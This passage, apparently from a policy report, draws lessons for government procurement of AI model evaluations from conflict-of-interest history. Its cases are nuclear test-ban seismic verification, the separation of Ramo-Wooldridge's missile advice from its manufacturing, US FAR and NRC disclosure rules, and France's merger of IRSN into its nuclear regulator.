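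Detection technology was probably a real obstacle to a test ban until the late 1960s. After that, the main question was how much risk from very small secret tests the United States would accept in return for a ban, which seismologists could not answer. Research had reduced that risk, but a president who wanted to keep testing could always point to the risk that remained.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

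In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They began observing it in 1976 without ratifying it. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American monitoring network, soon reported Soviet tests well above the limit.

The centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed in 1977 that its estimates needed a bias correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. As the worked example shows, half a correction can make a legal test look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

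Many of the experts who disagreed also had government funding. The Energy Department funded Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and depended on tests to develop them. Yet Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's treaty verification programme, told a Senate committee in February 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. His testimony is unusually credible because a weapons laboratory had little to gain from defending Soviet compliance. Paul Richards, who later wrote the history with Zavales, sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study. ARPA and the Air Force helped support his research for over three decades.

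The study found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. Measurement error alone would produce this result, because the estimates for about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be slightly too high.

These scientists could dissent while receiving government funding, but it wasn't easy. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes recalled resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at DARPA, a major funder of the field. His papers gradually attracted attention in the 1980s, and he took part in at least five congressional hearings. Critics of the official estimates could therefore take their case to Congress, which had its own technical staff and could hear them without the administration's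 permission.

They could also check the official conclusion without secret data. The constants in the government's formula were classified, but Sykes and colleagues used public earthquake bulletins to estimate the yields of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. The average yield was about 150 kilotons. Outsiders who doubt a confidential AI evaluation rarely have comparable public data.

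#### Uncertainty as an accusation

Officials said that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. This was possible, but van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. A country that cheated also couldn't control the direction of the error, and its 300-kiloton test was just as likely to measure 600 or above.

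Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining independent measurements from different types of wave. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K to the power of 1/√n. Two methods, each with a factor of 2, therefore give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. The government continued to quote the figure of 2.

The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX instead. In this method, inspectors lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well. CORRTEX also couldn't detect a secret explosion, because the host has to announce the test and let inspectors drill beside it. Soon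 after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, a senior arms control official wrote that some colleagues regarded these limitations as "virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete ban.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the system measure an American test. According to the Washington Post, it measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The higher reading was within the system's margin of error, so it didn't show that the Americans had cheated. Critics had been making the same argument about the Soviet tests.

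The government softened its charge in 1990, and that September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty with new verification rules. The scientists had been broadly right, but the official position took 13 years to change after the panel's half-sized correction. Van der Vink and Paine trace the problem to a conflict of interest inside the government, where the institutions judging whether a test ban could be verified opposed further limits on testing.

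### Private stations near the Soviet test site

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, tried to get better data from inside the Soviet Union. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. Cochran, who proposed the project, says NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American and Soviet seismologists had the first station running in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

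The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) contracted the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to install and run the equipment. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, about a sixth of ARPA's seismic research budget for that year. Private grants and donations covered the full cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

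This made the project financially independent of the US government, but not neutral. NRDC called itself an "honest broker", but its officials readily admitted that they wanted to push the Reagan administration into negotiating a ban (Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*). The project also needed the cooperation of the Soviet government, which had suspended its own tests and wanted Washington to do the same.

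Soviet officials required the stations to shut down during Soviet nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station before every test to have the instruments switched off and sealed, so NRDC couldn't measure the explosions that Washington was complaining about. The stations were out of action about half the time over the next two months or so.

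The seismologists could still study the offset between the test sites. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, so they could record American tests at the Kazakh stations and compare the signals with those at well-calibrated stations elsewhere. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Livermore had reached it too. The stations were also sensitive enough that one picked up a ten-ton chemical explosion 255 kilometres away.

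The Reagan administration made the American half of the project difficult. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test range unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet side refused, so the two teams chose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples. The Pentagon opposed the project, but NRDC reported quiet help from some officials.

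NRDC credited the project with helping persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Negotiators dropped the measure before it became law. NRDC also had reason to exaggerate its influence, and the Soviet pause in testing was putting pressure on Congress too. The project's effect on access to Soviet territory is easier to see. The United States had proposed a station in the Soviet city of Obninsk in 1979, but withdrew the offer because of export controls on the equipment, even though the Soviets had accepted. In April 1988, less than two years after NRDC's first station opened, the US Geological Survey and a group of American universities agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network. By 1993 that network had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union, including one at Obninsk.

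## Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation: separating advice from sales

Ramo-Wooldridge was a Los Angeles engineering company that directed the technical work on the US Air Force's first intercontinental ballistic missiles from 1954. The seismologists who advised on a test ban mostly wanted money for research, but Ramo-Wooldridge also wanted to become a manufacturer. The Air Force needed its advice but had to stop it from steering orders to itself. Those attempts led to two methods that US agencies still use: sponsoring research centres that keep out of the market, and applying conflict-of-interest rules to ordinary contractors.

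### A young firm directs the missile programme

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge founded the company in September 1953 with money from Thompson Products, a Cleveland maker of car and aircraft parts. Time's *Missiles Away* described it as a young electronics firm staffed by scientists who had broken away from Hughes Aircraft.

Both founders sat on the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, an Air Force panel under the mathematician John von Neumann, and their company gave the panel technical support. In February 1954 the panel recommended a crash programme under new management. The Air Force then hired Ramo-Wooldridge to provide the technical half of that management. The firm had therefore helped to create demand for its own services, as Gladstone did seventy years later.

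A declassified report released by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency, attributes the Air Force's decision to urgency and a shortage of skills. Neither industry nor the Air Force had enough competent people to manage a whole missile system. Ramo-Wooldridge quickly recruited scientists and engineers from universities, companies and laboratories. Convair, which was already developing the Atlas missile, kept most of the engineering work on it, but Ramo-Wooldridge now set technical requirements and supervised Convair and the other manufacturers.

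In return, the company accepted a ban on making hardware for the same programme. The Air Force also limited the company's part in choosing suppliers. According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), Ramo-Wooldridge's staff gave technical advice to the joint committee that considered bids for each group of components, but had no voice in the final choice. This was probably a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the Air Force hired the firm because its own people couldn't judge the technology, they would rarely have had grounds to overrule the firm's advice.

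### Why rivals objected

Manufacturers disliked the arrangement from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's missile division and Ramo-Wooldridge had taken over many powers that traditionally belonged to hardware makers. Some complaints were therefore about lost status, and aircraft companies would have made them about any outside supervisor.

The complaints about fairness were stronger. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers inspected other companies' designs, so they could learn from a rival's best ideas. They also helped to decide what the Air Force would need next, and could favour equipment that their own company was good at making. The ban removed the immediate reward for such favouritism, but it covered only the missile programme, so a firm could still use what it learned there to sell electronics or spacecraft elsewhere.

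These worries grew as the company did. Ramo-Wooldridge put its missile work into a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), which also built Pioneer 1, a Moon probe launched in October 1958. That month Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, and the combined company later shortened its name to TRW. The merger put the adviser on the country's most important missiles in the same group as a large parts manufacturer.

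TRW responded by separating the two businesses. It gave STL its own board and management, an early form of firewall. A firewall like this can stop documents from moving between teams, but STL's profits still went to TRW, so STL's managers had a reason to care how the rest of the group was doing.

The Air Force could reply that the arrangement worked. It had wanted speed most, and Atlas flew its full range in November 1958, less than five years after the panel's report. Nobody can say how much later it would have flown under a conventional manufacturer.

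### The inquiry of 1959 and the Aerospace Corporation

In early 1959 a House subcommittee under Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, held hearings on the management of missile programmes. In September the full committee reported that it was not satisfied that the separation between STL and its parent had solved the problem. It recommended converting STL into a non-profit institution similar to RAND, the research institute that advised the Air Force.

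The Air Force instead created the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that opened in June 1960, recruited many of its first engineers from STL and took over the advisory work on new space and missile projects. STL kept the technical direction of existing missiles, including Minuteman, because changing engineers midway would have caused delays. So the best-known separation of advice from sales was only partial, and TRW continued to advise on Minuteman for decades.

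TRW gained from the change too. It lost its place as the main adviser on new projects but could now compete to build them, and it later made the Vela satellites for detecting nuclear explosions.

### Research centres with a long-term sponsor

The Aerospace Corporation runs what US law now calls a federally funded research and development centre. Livermore, the weapons laboratory that defended Soviet compliance, is another. A university, a non-profit or a company may operate one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires a centre to meet a special long-term need that the agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively.

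Such a centre has privileges and duties that an ordinary contractor lacks:

- **A long-term sponsor.** The agency and the centre sign an agreement that sets out the centre's mission and provides for periodic reviews, as the FAR's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires. Each term lasts at most five years, but the FAR allows renewals after a review, with no limit on their number.
- **Access to information.** The centre can see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data beyond what an ordinary contractor would see.
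- **Limits on competition.** The centre may not bid against other organisations for ordinary federal contracts. It therefore has much less to gain from a rival's secrets.

The Aerospace Corporation claims that such centres eliminate conflicts of interest because they neither compete with industry nor make products. They do eliminate the conflict that ended Ramo-Wooldridge's arrangement, but a centre still has an interest in its sponsor renewing the agreement. The ban on bidding also need not cover a parent organisation's other businesses, so a parent could run one centre that advises an agency and another business that sells to it. TRW was organised in roughly this way in 1959.

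#### Dependence, cost and competition

Critics worry most about the centres' dependence on government money. An older federal definition required a centre to get at least 70% of its funding from the government, and many get nearly all of it from one agency. Such an adviser has no equipment to sell, but it can lose almost all its funding by annoying one client. Defenders usually reply that a five-year agreement gives staff enough security to speak frankly. Livermore's testimony to Congress shows that staff can do so, although a large weapons laboratory is much harder to replace than a small team of AI evaluators.

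Critics also object to the centres' cost. GAO reported in 2008 that agencies had spent $13 billion on 38 centres in 2006, an average of about $340 million each. Huge nuclear laboratories inflate that average, but even a small centre needs permanent staff and secure buildings. The agencies also reimbursed the centres' costs, which gives an operator little reason to economise. However, a fixed price would be difficult to set for open-ended research and might encourage a centre to stop as soon as it had met the contract's literal terms.

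The same audit found that three of the four departments it examined generally held open competitions for the contract to run a centre, while the Defense Department consistently made awards without one. Supporters of direct awards say that a centre builds up knowledge over decades and that a new operator would have to start again. They have a point, but the sponsor that reviews the centre every five years has also come to rely on it, so it may not look very hard for a replacement. The departments that held competitions show that long service and some competition can coexist.

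GAO also found a gap in the protection against personal conflicts of interest. The Defense and Energy departments had detailed requirements for centres to check their employees' interests, but two other departments' requirements were too vague. Even a centre that sells nothing could employ a specialist who owns shares in a company it is evaluating.

### Rules for ordinary contractors

Most advice comes from ordinary contractors, which still serve other clients and sell products. In 1962 a review led by David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, warned that the government was relying on contractors for decisions that officials should make. The Defense Department issued general rules on organisational conflicts of interest the next year.

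Subpart 9.5 of the FAR keeps the Ramo-Wooldridge ban. A contractor that directs the engineering of a system, without overall responsibility for building it, may not supply the system or its major parts, or work as a subcontractor or consultant for a company that does. The ban covers only that system. In one of the official examples, a company that directs work on a submarine's engines can't supply the turbines but can sell the navigation equipment.

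Officials have four main remedies.

Exclusion keeps a contractor out of a competition it could have shaped. The restriction must end on a fixed date or after an identifiable event, such as the award of the first production contract. Companies that develop a product are exempt, because the government wants the best developers and accepts their head start.

Under **information barriers**, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary data while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect the data and use it only for that job. In the FAR's example, a firm studying lasers for an agency may not use its competitors' data to sell lasers.

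Disclosure lets officials know that a conflict exists. The existing disclosure rules are weak because officials who need information about a bidder must look first in government files and readily available sources, such as trade journals and credit reports. A private contract with an AI developer is unlikely to appear in any of them.

A **waiver** lets the agency proceed despite a conflict. The request must be in writing and describe how serious the conflict is. The agency head may delegate the decision, but no lower than the head of the office responsible for the contracting. This makes a senior person answerable for the risk but doesn't reduce it.

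#### The rewriting of the rules since 2025

The Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025. Most agencies now follow model texts from the FAR Council as interim replacements, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The model text for contractor qualifications, which includes the conflict-of-interest rules, came out on 21 August 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025)).

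The conflict rules changed very little. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a law firm's comparison, shows that the Ramo-Wooldridge ban, the limits on writing requirements and the waiver procedure survived. Most edits replace "shall" with "must". Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025) shows that the rules on research centres moved to their own subpart, with separate sections on establishing, using, reviewing and closing a centre.

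The bigger reform is still pending. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would require bidders to disclose relevant conflicts, including particular clients if the official asks about them, and to update the disclosure when the facts change. Any plan for reducing a conflict would become part of the contract, so violating the plan would breach the contract. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* and Crowell & Moring's *Part 3 Focus Points* both report that the new model text left these changes for later. Officials withdrew a similar 2011 proposal after it had been pending for almost ten years.

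Formal rulemaking on the overhaul began in June 2026. The White House budget office announced that the proposals included a review of the rules, with public input, at least every four years (OMB, 2026). On 18 September the council proposed permanent versions of the parts on contractor qualifications and research. Comments closed on 19 October, and Wiley notes that the proposals give no date for final rules. An agency that hires an AI evaluator now would be wise to write its own disclosure clause.

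### An AI test standard and its author

Suppose an agency pays an invented company, Fairlead, $400,000 to write a standard for testing whether AI models can break into computer networks. While Fairlead is writing it, officials show the company the budget for the tests and a rival evaluator's confidential methods. The next year the agency offers $3 million for running the tests on ten models, and Fairlead bids. Fairlead also earns $1 million a year from the developer of two of those models.

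All three kinds of conflict arise. Fairlead may have biased the ground rules, for example by requiring a simulated network that it already owns and that a rival would need six months to build. It might have chosen that network for good scientific reasons, but nobody else can be sure. Its objectivity is impaired because it would be judging a paying client's models and because poor results might expose faults in its own standard. It has also had unequal access to information, since other bidders saw neither the budget nor the rival's methods.

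| Remedy | What it would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude Fairlead | Remove its reward for writing a standard that suits it | The agency loses a qualified tester |
| Send the client's two models to another firm | Stop Fairlead from judging its client's products | It could still be harsh on the client's competitors |
| Share the budget with all bidders | Remove that advantage | The rival's methods must stay secret |
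| Put a firewall between the standard's authors and the bid team | Protect the rival's methods | Both teams still work for the same owners |
| Require disclosure | Reveal the client to the agency | The agency must still act on it |
| Grant a waiver | Let Fairlead run the tests | All three conflicts |

The exclusion rule seems to fit the case. It bars a company from supplying services if the company prepared material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to the agency's description of the work. The FAR gives a similar example, in which a company that defines the performance of a rocket fuel can't then win the contract to develop or produce it.

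But the rules exempt contractors that took part in development and design, and Fairlead, unlike the rocket-fuel company, could argue that it had developed what it described. Many AI evaluators could claim this exemption, because they usually work out what to measure by building and trying out tests. An agency that wants exclusion to work should therefore settle whether the exemption applies in the first contract, before Fairlead has written anything.

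If Fairlead makes a 10% profit on each contract, it would earn $40,000 from writing the standard and $300,000 from running the tests. If it couldn't do both, it would probably turn down the standard, and the agency might have to hire a less experienced author. But the rules let a contractor bid if more than one contractor helped to prepare the description of the work, so Fairlead could write the standard with two rivals, and all three could compete to run the tests. The three would check one another's worst biases but share an interest in a standard that newcomers find hard to meet.

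The conflict over the client's models is easier to reduce. The agency could move the testing of the client's two models, worth $300,000 each or $600,000 in total, to another firm and ask that firm to repeat a few of Fairlead's other tests. This would catch favouritism towards the client and some unfairness to its competitors. The specific rule on evaluation services wouldn't require these steps, because it covers the evaluation of offers to sell something to the government, and the agency isn't buying the models. Officials would have to rely on the general principle that a contractor should not hold conflicting roles.

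A research centre could write the standard instead, while Fairlead and its rivals compete to run the tests. NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity centre run by the non-profit MITRE, so an American agency might not need to create one. The centre would have no testing business or paying developer to favour. It would be less useful if its sponsoring agency wanted a lenient standard, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with American AI companies, because the centre would depend on that agency for its next five years of work.

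## How nuclear regulators buy technical expertise

Most people who understand reactors well enough to judge them have worked for the companies that build or run them, so nuclear regulators have the same trouble finding independent experts as agencies that buy AI tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies unusually strict conflict-of-interest rules to its outside suppliers. France kept its experts in a separate public institute for more than twenty years, then merged most of it into the regulator in 2025.

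### The NRC's outside experts

The NRC has about 2,800 staff but buys some of its research and some help with licence reviews. It buys this work from commercial firms and from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Outside organisations run these laboratories under contract, as the Aerospace Corporation runs its centre for the Air Force. For example, Sandia National Laboratories assists the offices that license reactors under the NRC's *Technical Assistance in Support of Agency Programs*.

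In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with Department of Energy laboratories, worth about $365 million in total (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories*, 2010). Under the longest-running agreement, dating from 1997, Pacific Northwest Laboratory carried out environmental reviews of applications to renew reactor licences.

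The laboratories have equipment for handling radioactive parts, and they probably depend much less on electricity companies than a commercial consultancy does. But they belong to the Department of Energy, which develops nuclear technology and sometimes needs an NRC licence itself. Callan (1998), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, warned the commissioners that in such cases a laboratory could be helping to assess its own sponsor. Travers (1999), in a paper with the same title, reported on who else could do the work if conflicts ruled the laboratories out.

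According to E&E News' *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump*, the leaders of Idaho National Laboratory have since proposed more direct competition. They want to let developers of advanced reactors choose a licensing process run by the Energy Department, with advice from the laboratory, instead of the NRC's. If Congress agreed, the NRC would be buying expertise from a rival regulator's laboratories.

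### Section 170A and what a bidder must disclose

Under the ordinary US purchasing rules, officials look for a bidder's conflicts of interest mainly in government files and trade journals. Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1978, instead requires anyone who wants to sell research, evaluations or technical support to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to first provide all relevant information about possible conflicts, according to the text published by FindLaw. The NRC may sign if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract have avoided it. Otherwise, it may sign only if it concludes that the contract is in the country's best interests and adds conditions that reduce the conflict.

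NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Acquisition Regulation* fills in the details. A bidder must declare whether it:

- advises any company the NRC regulates on a similar matter or in the same technical area;
- would be evaluating its own products, or products it has helped another company to develop or sell;
- works or is seeking work at a reactor site where it would do the same kind of job for the NRC;
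- has any other role that could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage.

The declaration may include the scope and dates of the private work and the phone number of someone at the client who knows about it, so an official can verify the details. Consultants and subcontractors must make the same declaration if their share of the work exceeds $10,000.

The regulation also gives worked examples, all about an invented company.

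| Work for the NRC | The company's other work | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing a reactor component | Similar analyses for the reactor's manufacturer | No contract, since other qualified firms exist |
| Analysing a component of an advanced reactor | Unrelated projects for several utilities | Contract, with a ban on similar work for the reactor's developer |
| Reviewing licence applications | Another division provides the same services to an applicant | No contract |
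| A $5 million analysis at a utility's site | A $100,000 job moving the utility's spent fuel | Both allowed |
| A $75,000 share in a site inspection | A $100 million turbine project at the same site | No contract |

In the licence-review example, the NRC doesn't accept an internal firewall, because the conflict-of-interest rules apply to the whole company. A regulator following this approach would have treated Ramo-Wooldridge's missile subsidiary and its parent as one supplier. It would do the same today with Faculty and the Accenture staff who work inside Anthropic.

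The last two examples depend partly on the relative value of the contracts. A small government contract gives a supplier little reason to risk a much larger private one. By that reasoning, the modest sums governments pay for AI evaluations make conflicts of interest worse, since many evaluators could earn more from a single developer.

Under the regulation, a contractor's reputation for resisting temptation is also irrelevant to whether it has a conflict of interest. Faculty's main defence of its work for AISI was that governments and developers trusted it, which would not have shown that it had no conflict under this regulation.

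Restrictions can last beyond the contract. If a company analyses leaking steam generator tubes for the NRC at one of a utility's sites, it must wait a year before doing the same analysis for the utility at another of its sites. This stops a supplier from using government work to win private work.

#### When the NRC may waive the rule

The NRC may waive its conflict-of-interest policy only if the work is vital to its programme, nobody without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and the NRC can neutralise the conflict by reviewing the contractor's work. The agency's executive director for operations decides, and the written justification goes into a public document room.

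In the regulation's example, the NRC needs help revising its guidance on protecting workers from breathing in radioactive material. The only technically acceptable bidder also runs such protection programmes for nuclear plants. A waiver may be justified, but officials would have to explain how they would guard against bias.

The law is more lenient towards the Energy Department's laboratories. The NRC may hire one of them despite a conflict it can't reduce at all, as long as it has "adequate justification" to proceed. Congress presumably wanted the NRC to keep access to skills or equipment that exist nowhere else. But the exception removes the protection when a laboratory's ties to the department are hardest to manage.

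### Do suppliers and officials follow the rules?

The 2010 audit found that the NRC was complying with section 170A. Auditors took a random sample of 37 laboratory agreements and found that officials had considered conflicts of interest in 35. Six files showed a potential conflict, and officials had obtained waivers for three and resolved the other three. If the sample was typical, about 15 of the 186 agreements had waivers.

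The NRC did much worse at explaining why it had chosen a laboratory over a private company. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged 20 of 38 justifications weak or inadequate, and 32 of the files didn't show that anyone had considered a commercial firm. Some justifications called a laboratory's abilities unique when other organisations probably had them too, much like DSIT's early claims that only one supplier could write its AI tests. Executives at a private research organisation said it could do 12 of 18 types of work that the NRC had given to laboratories for their "unique abilities". The auditors noted that this didn't prove the organisation could meet the NRC's specific needs, but the NRC could have found out by surveying the market.

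These findings are sixteen years old and cover only the laboratories. The audit also tested whether officials had dealt with the conflicts in their files, so it doesn't show whether suppliers had declared all their conflicts.

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large engineering contractor, is the clearest case of a supplier accused of failing to disclose conflicts of interest. Between 1992 and 2000 it helped the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider a rule that could have allowed companies to release or recycle very slightly radioactive material. According to the Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million*, the government alleged that SAIC repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts while doing business with organisations that stood to gain from the rule.

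In 2008 a jury found that SAIC had breached its contract and made false claims. An appeals court upheld the contract judgment in 2010 but ordered a new trial on the false claims allegations because of faulty jury instructions. SAIC settled for $1.5 million in 2014, with no finding of liability on those allegations. The NRC had dropped the proposed rule in 2005, so any bias in SAIC's work didn't lead to weaker protection. But the case ended fourteen years after the work did, so officials can't rely on the courts to correct biased advice in time. The NRC can bar a company from future contracts for hiding a conflict of interest, which may be a stronger deterrent for a firm that depends on government work.

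The NRC's appointed advisers can also have conflicts of interest, and the contracting rules don't cover them. Axios' *Conflicts found on nuclear medicine safety panel* (2024) reports that the NRC's inspector general found conflicts among advisers on nuclear medicine. They had been considering whether hospitals should report injections in which a radioactive drug leaked into the surrounding tissue. The NRC had no policy requiring anyone to review such advisers for conflicts. An AI agency with strict rules for contractors could leave the same gap if it also took advice from unpaid experts or staff seconded from developers.

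### Following a dollar from a reactor owner to a contractor

The nuclear industry pays for most of this system. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the agency's budget at $971.5 million, of which it must recover $818.8 million (84%) in fees from the companies and institutions it regulates. Taxpayers cover most of the rest, including work on security and on rules for advanced reactors.

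About 23% of the fee income comes from charges for particular services. The NRC bills $337 an hour for its staff's time and generally adds the cost of contractors separately. If a laboratory charged the NRC $50,000 to check a company's application, the NRC would normally add the $50,000 to that company's bill.

The other 77% comes from annual fees, including $5,554,000 for each operating power reactor. These fees pay for general work such as research. A dollar of a reactor's annual fee reaches an outside researcher roughly as follows:

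1. The owner pays the dollar to the NRC, which keeps it, and Congress's contribution to the budget falls by the same amount.
2. About eight cents go to research on operating reactors, which has a budget of $42.6 million. The annual fees from all 95 reactors come to $527.6 million.
3. About four of those eight cents pay the NRC's own research staff, if its 99 researchers cost as much as its average reactor safety employee, about $229,000.
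4. The remaining four cents, or about $210,000 per reactor, go mostly to laboratories and companies under contracts that the NRC awards and manages.

The owner has no say in who receives those four cents and can't withhold them if a study is unwelcome. This is the arrangement's main advantage over an AI developer hiring its own evaluator. The same arrangement could in principle work for AI audits.

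An industry that pays for reviews through a regulator can't choose the reviewer, but it can still press Congress or the president for less review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cap what it charges for reviews, and the caps took effect in August 2026. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC would probably have to pay for further outside analysis from other funds, which gives it a reason to stop asking questions. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* also proposes cutting research on operating reactors by 16%, to $36.0 million.

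Staff losses make contractors harder to supervise. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer people working directly on its programmes in 2026 than the year before, mainly because of voluntary resignations. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published that September, called for the agency to assess its workforce needs better as it prepares for many more applications for advanced reactors. A regulator with too few engineers needs more outside help but is less able to check it for bias, so it has more trouble meeting its own conditions for a waiver.

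### France's separate institute, and the merger

France created its Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) in 2001 from two older bodies, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. One belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which develops nuclear technology, and the other to the health ministry. The change gave nuclear experts some distance from the CEA, which promoted reactors. IRSN analysed risks and gave technical opinions to the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), an independent regulator from 2006, which made the decisions. IRSN delivered 179 expert opinions to ASN in 2024, according to ASNR (2025), the authority that has since replaced both.

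The government wanted to combine the two bodies. ASNR (2026) describes the resulting law of 21 May 2024 as a response to the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. A single organisation can plan a review from start to finish, without one body waiting for the other. It can also respond faster in an accident, and ASNR now has one crisis centre. In its annual report, ASNR (2026) adds that in-house expertise is the basis of its technical autonomy, since a regulator that understands the evidence can judge it for itself.

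Opponents of the merger between ASN and IRSN feared that decision-makers would influence the experts. The CGT, one of France's main trade union confederations, argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. That argument is no weaker because unions also had jobs and working conditions to defend. Staff representatives gave a unanimous negative opinion on the draft decrees for the merger, according to a later Assemblée nationale record. The decrees also moved some IRSN staff and activities to the defence ministry or the CEA, which partly reversed the earlier separation.

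The disagreement over merging IRSN and ASN is largely about whether outsiders can see when a regulator overrules its experts. Under the old system, if IRSN recommended a costly repair and ASN didn't require it, the two positions came from different organisations. In a merged authority, a manager could ask for a softer opinion before anyone outside had read the first draft. The authority could reduce this risk by having experts sign their opinions and publishing them before it decides.

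To provide some protection, Parliament had OPECST, its office for evaluating science and technology, examine the new authority's draft internal rules, including how they separated expertise from decisions and whether the results would be public. The Senate added this review to the law despite the government's reluctance, the lower house removed it, and a joint committee restored it.

#### The first evidence on published opinions

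ASNR began work on 1 January 2025. The early evidence on openness is encouraging, but it comes from the authority itself. ASNR (2026) says in its first-year report that it has defined how it will publish expert opinions. In a June 2026 joint statement with two bodies concerned with nuclear transparency, it lists expert opinions among the documents it publishes systematically (ASNR, HCTISN and ANCCLI, 2026).

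A sceptic would compare the number of opinions ASNR now publishes with the 179 that IRSN delivered in 2024, and check whether they appear before or after the decision and how often the authority departs from them. If the number of opinions held steady but disagreements disappeared, the critics would have a strong case. It may take several years and a few contentious decisions before anyone can judge the merger fairly.

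### Permanent experts or one contract at a time?

A permanent body costs more in quiet periods because it has to pay its specialists even when the regulator has no work for them. ASNR's budget for 2025 was €380 million, although this also covers inspections and research. The NRC's laboratory agreements in 2009 were much cheaper, at $73 million a year even if all $365 million had been spent within five years. But the NRC could buy expertise this way because the Energy Department maintained the laboratories between jobs. A regulator without access to laboratories that someone else maintains would have to pay for the standing capacity itself or go without some of it.

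A new contractor has to learn why a regulator accepted a design twenty years ago, which permanent experts would remember. The NRC has often dealt with this by returning to the same laboratory, and it accepts accumulated knowledge as a reason to do so. This preserves continuity, but it gives the laboratory some of the security of a permanent institute without the same public duties.

Openness depends more on publication rules than on the type of organisation. The NRC publishes many contractors' reports in a numbered series, with a notice that the views are not necessarily its own, so a contractor's conclusions can reach the public even if the agency disagrees. The American AI testing centre employs its own experts and has published much less since the summer of 2026.

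A permanent institute can better resist everyday pressure because officials can't punish it by giving the next job to someone else. The government can still reorganise it, as happened to IRSN. A basis in law helps somewhat. According to an NRC summary, the presidential order that capped the NRC's fees also cut its reactor safety advisory committee to the minimum needed for its legal duties. The president couldn't abolish the committee because Congress had assigned it those duties. The AI testing centre has no such legal protection.

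### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An American power reactor can't operate without a licence, so the NRC can demand information, refuse permission and collect fees. AISI and the American AI testing centre have none of these powers. The European Commission has more power, but developers don't need its permission to release a model.

Reactors also change slowly. The NRC can spend years studying how a metal part cracks and use the results at dozens of plants for decades. A five-year programme to test a particular AI model would finish long after its developer had replaced it. AI agencies may need permanent staff who can keep revising the research questions, and short contracts for specialised work.

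The largest difference between nuclear and AI regulation is the supply of public experts. The United States had 17 Energy Department laboratories in 2010, and France built up its institute over two decades. The European tender for AI evaluations provides about €3 million a year, less than a hundredth of ASNR's budget. Many of the best AI evaluators also have to take work from developers to get access to unreleased models. If an AI agency adopted the NRC's conflict rules unchanged, it would probably have to exclude its strongest bidders or grant waivers constantly.

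Frequent waivers would still be an improvement if the agency published them. In Faculty's case, DSIT would have had to disclose the firm's relationship with OpenAI, explain why no other supplier could do the work and describe how its own staff would check the results.

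## Who should pay the evaluator: field evidence and a proposed clearinghouse

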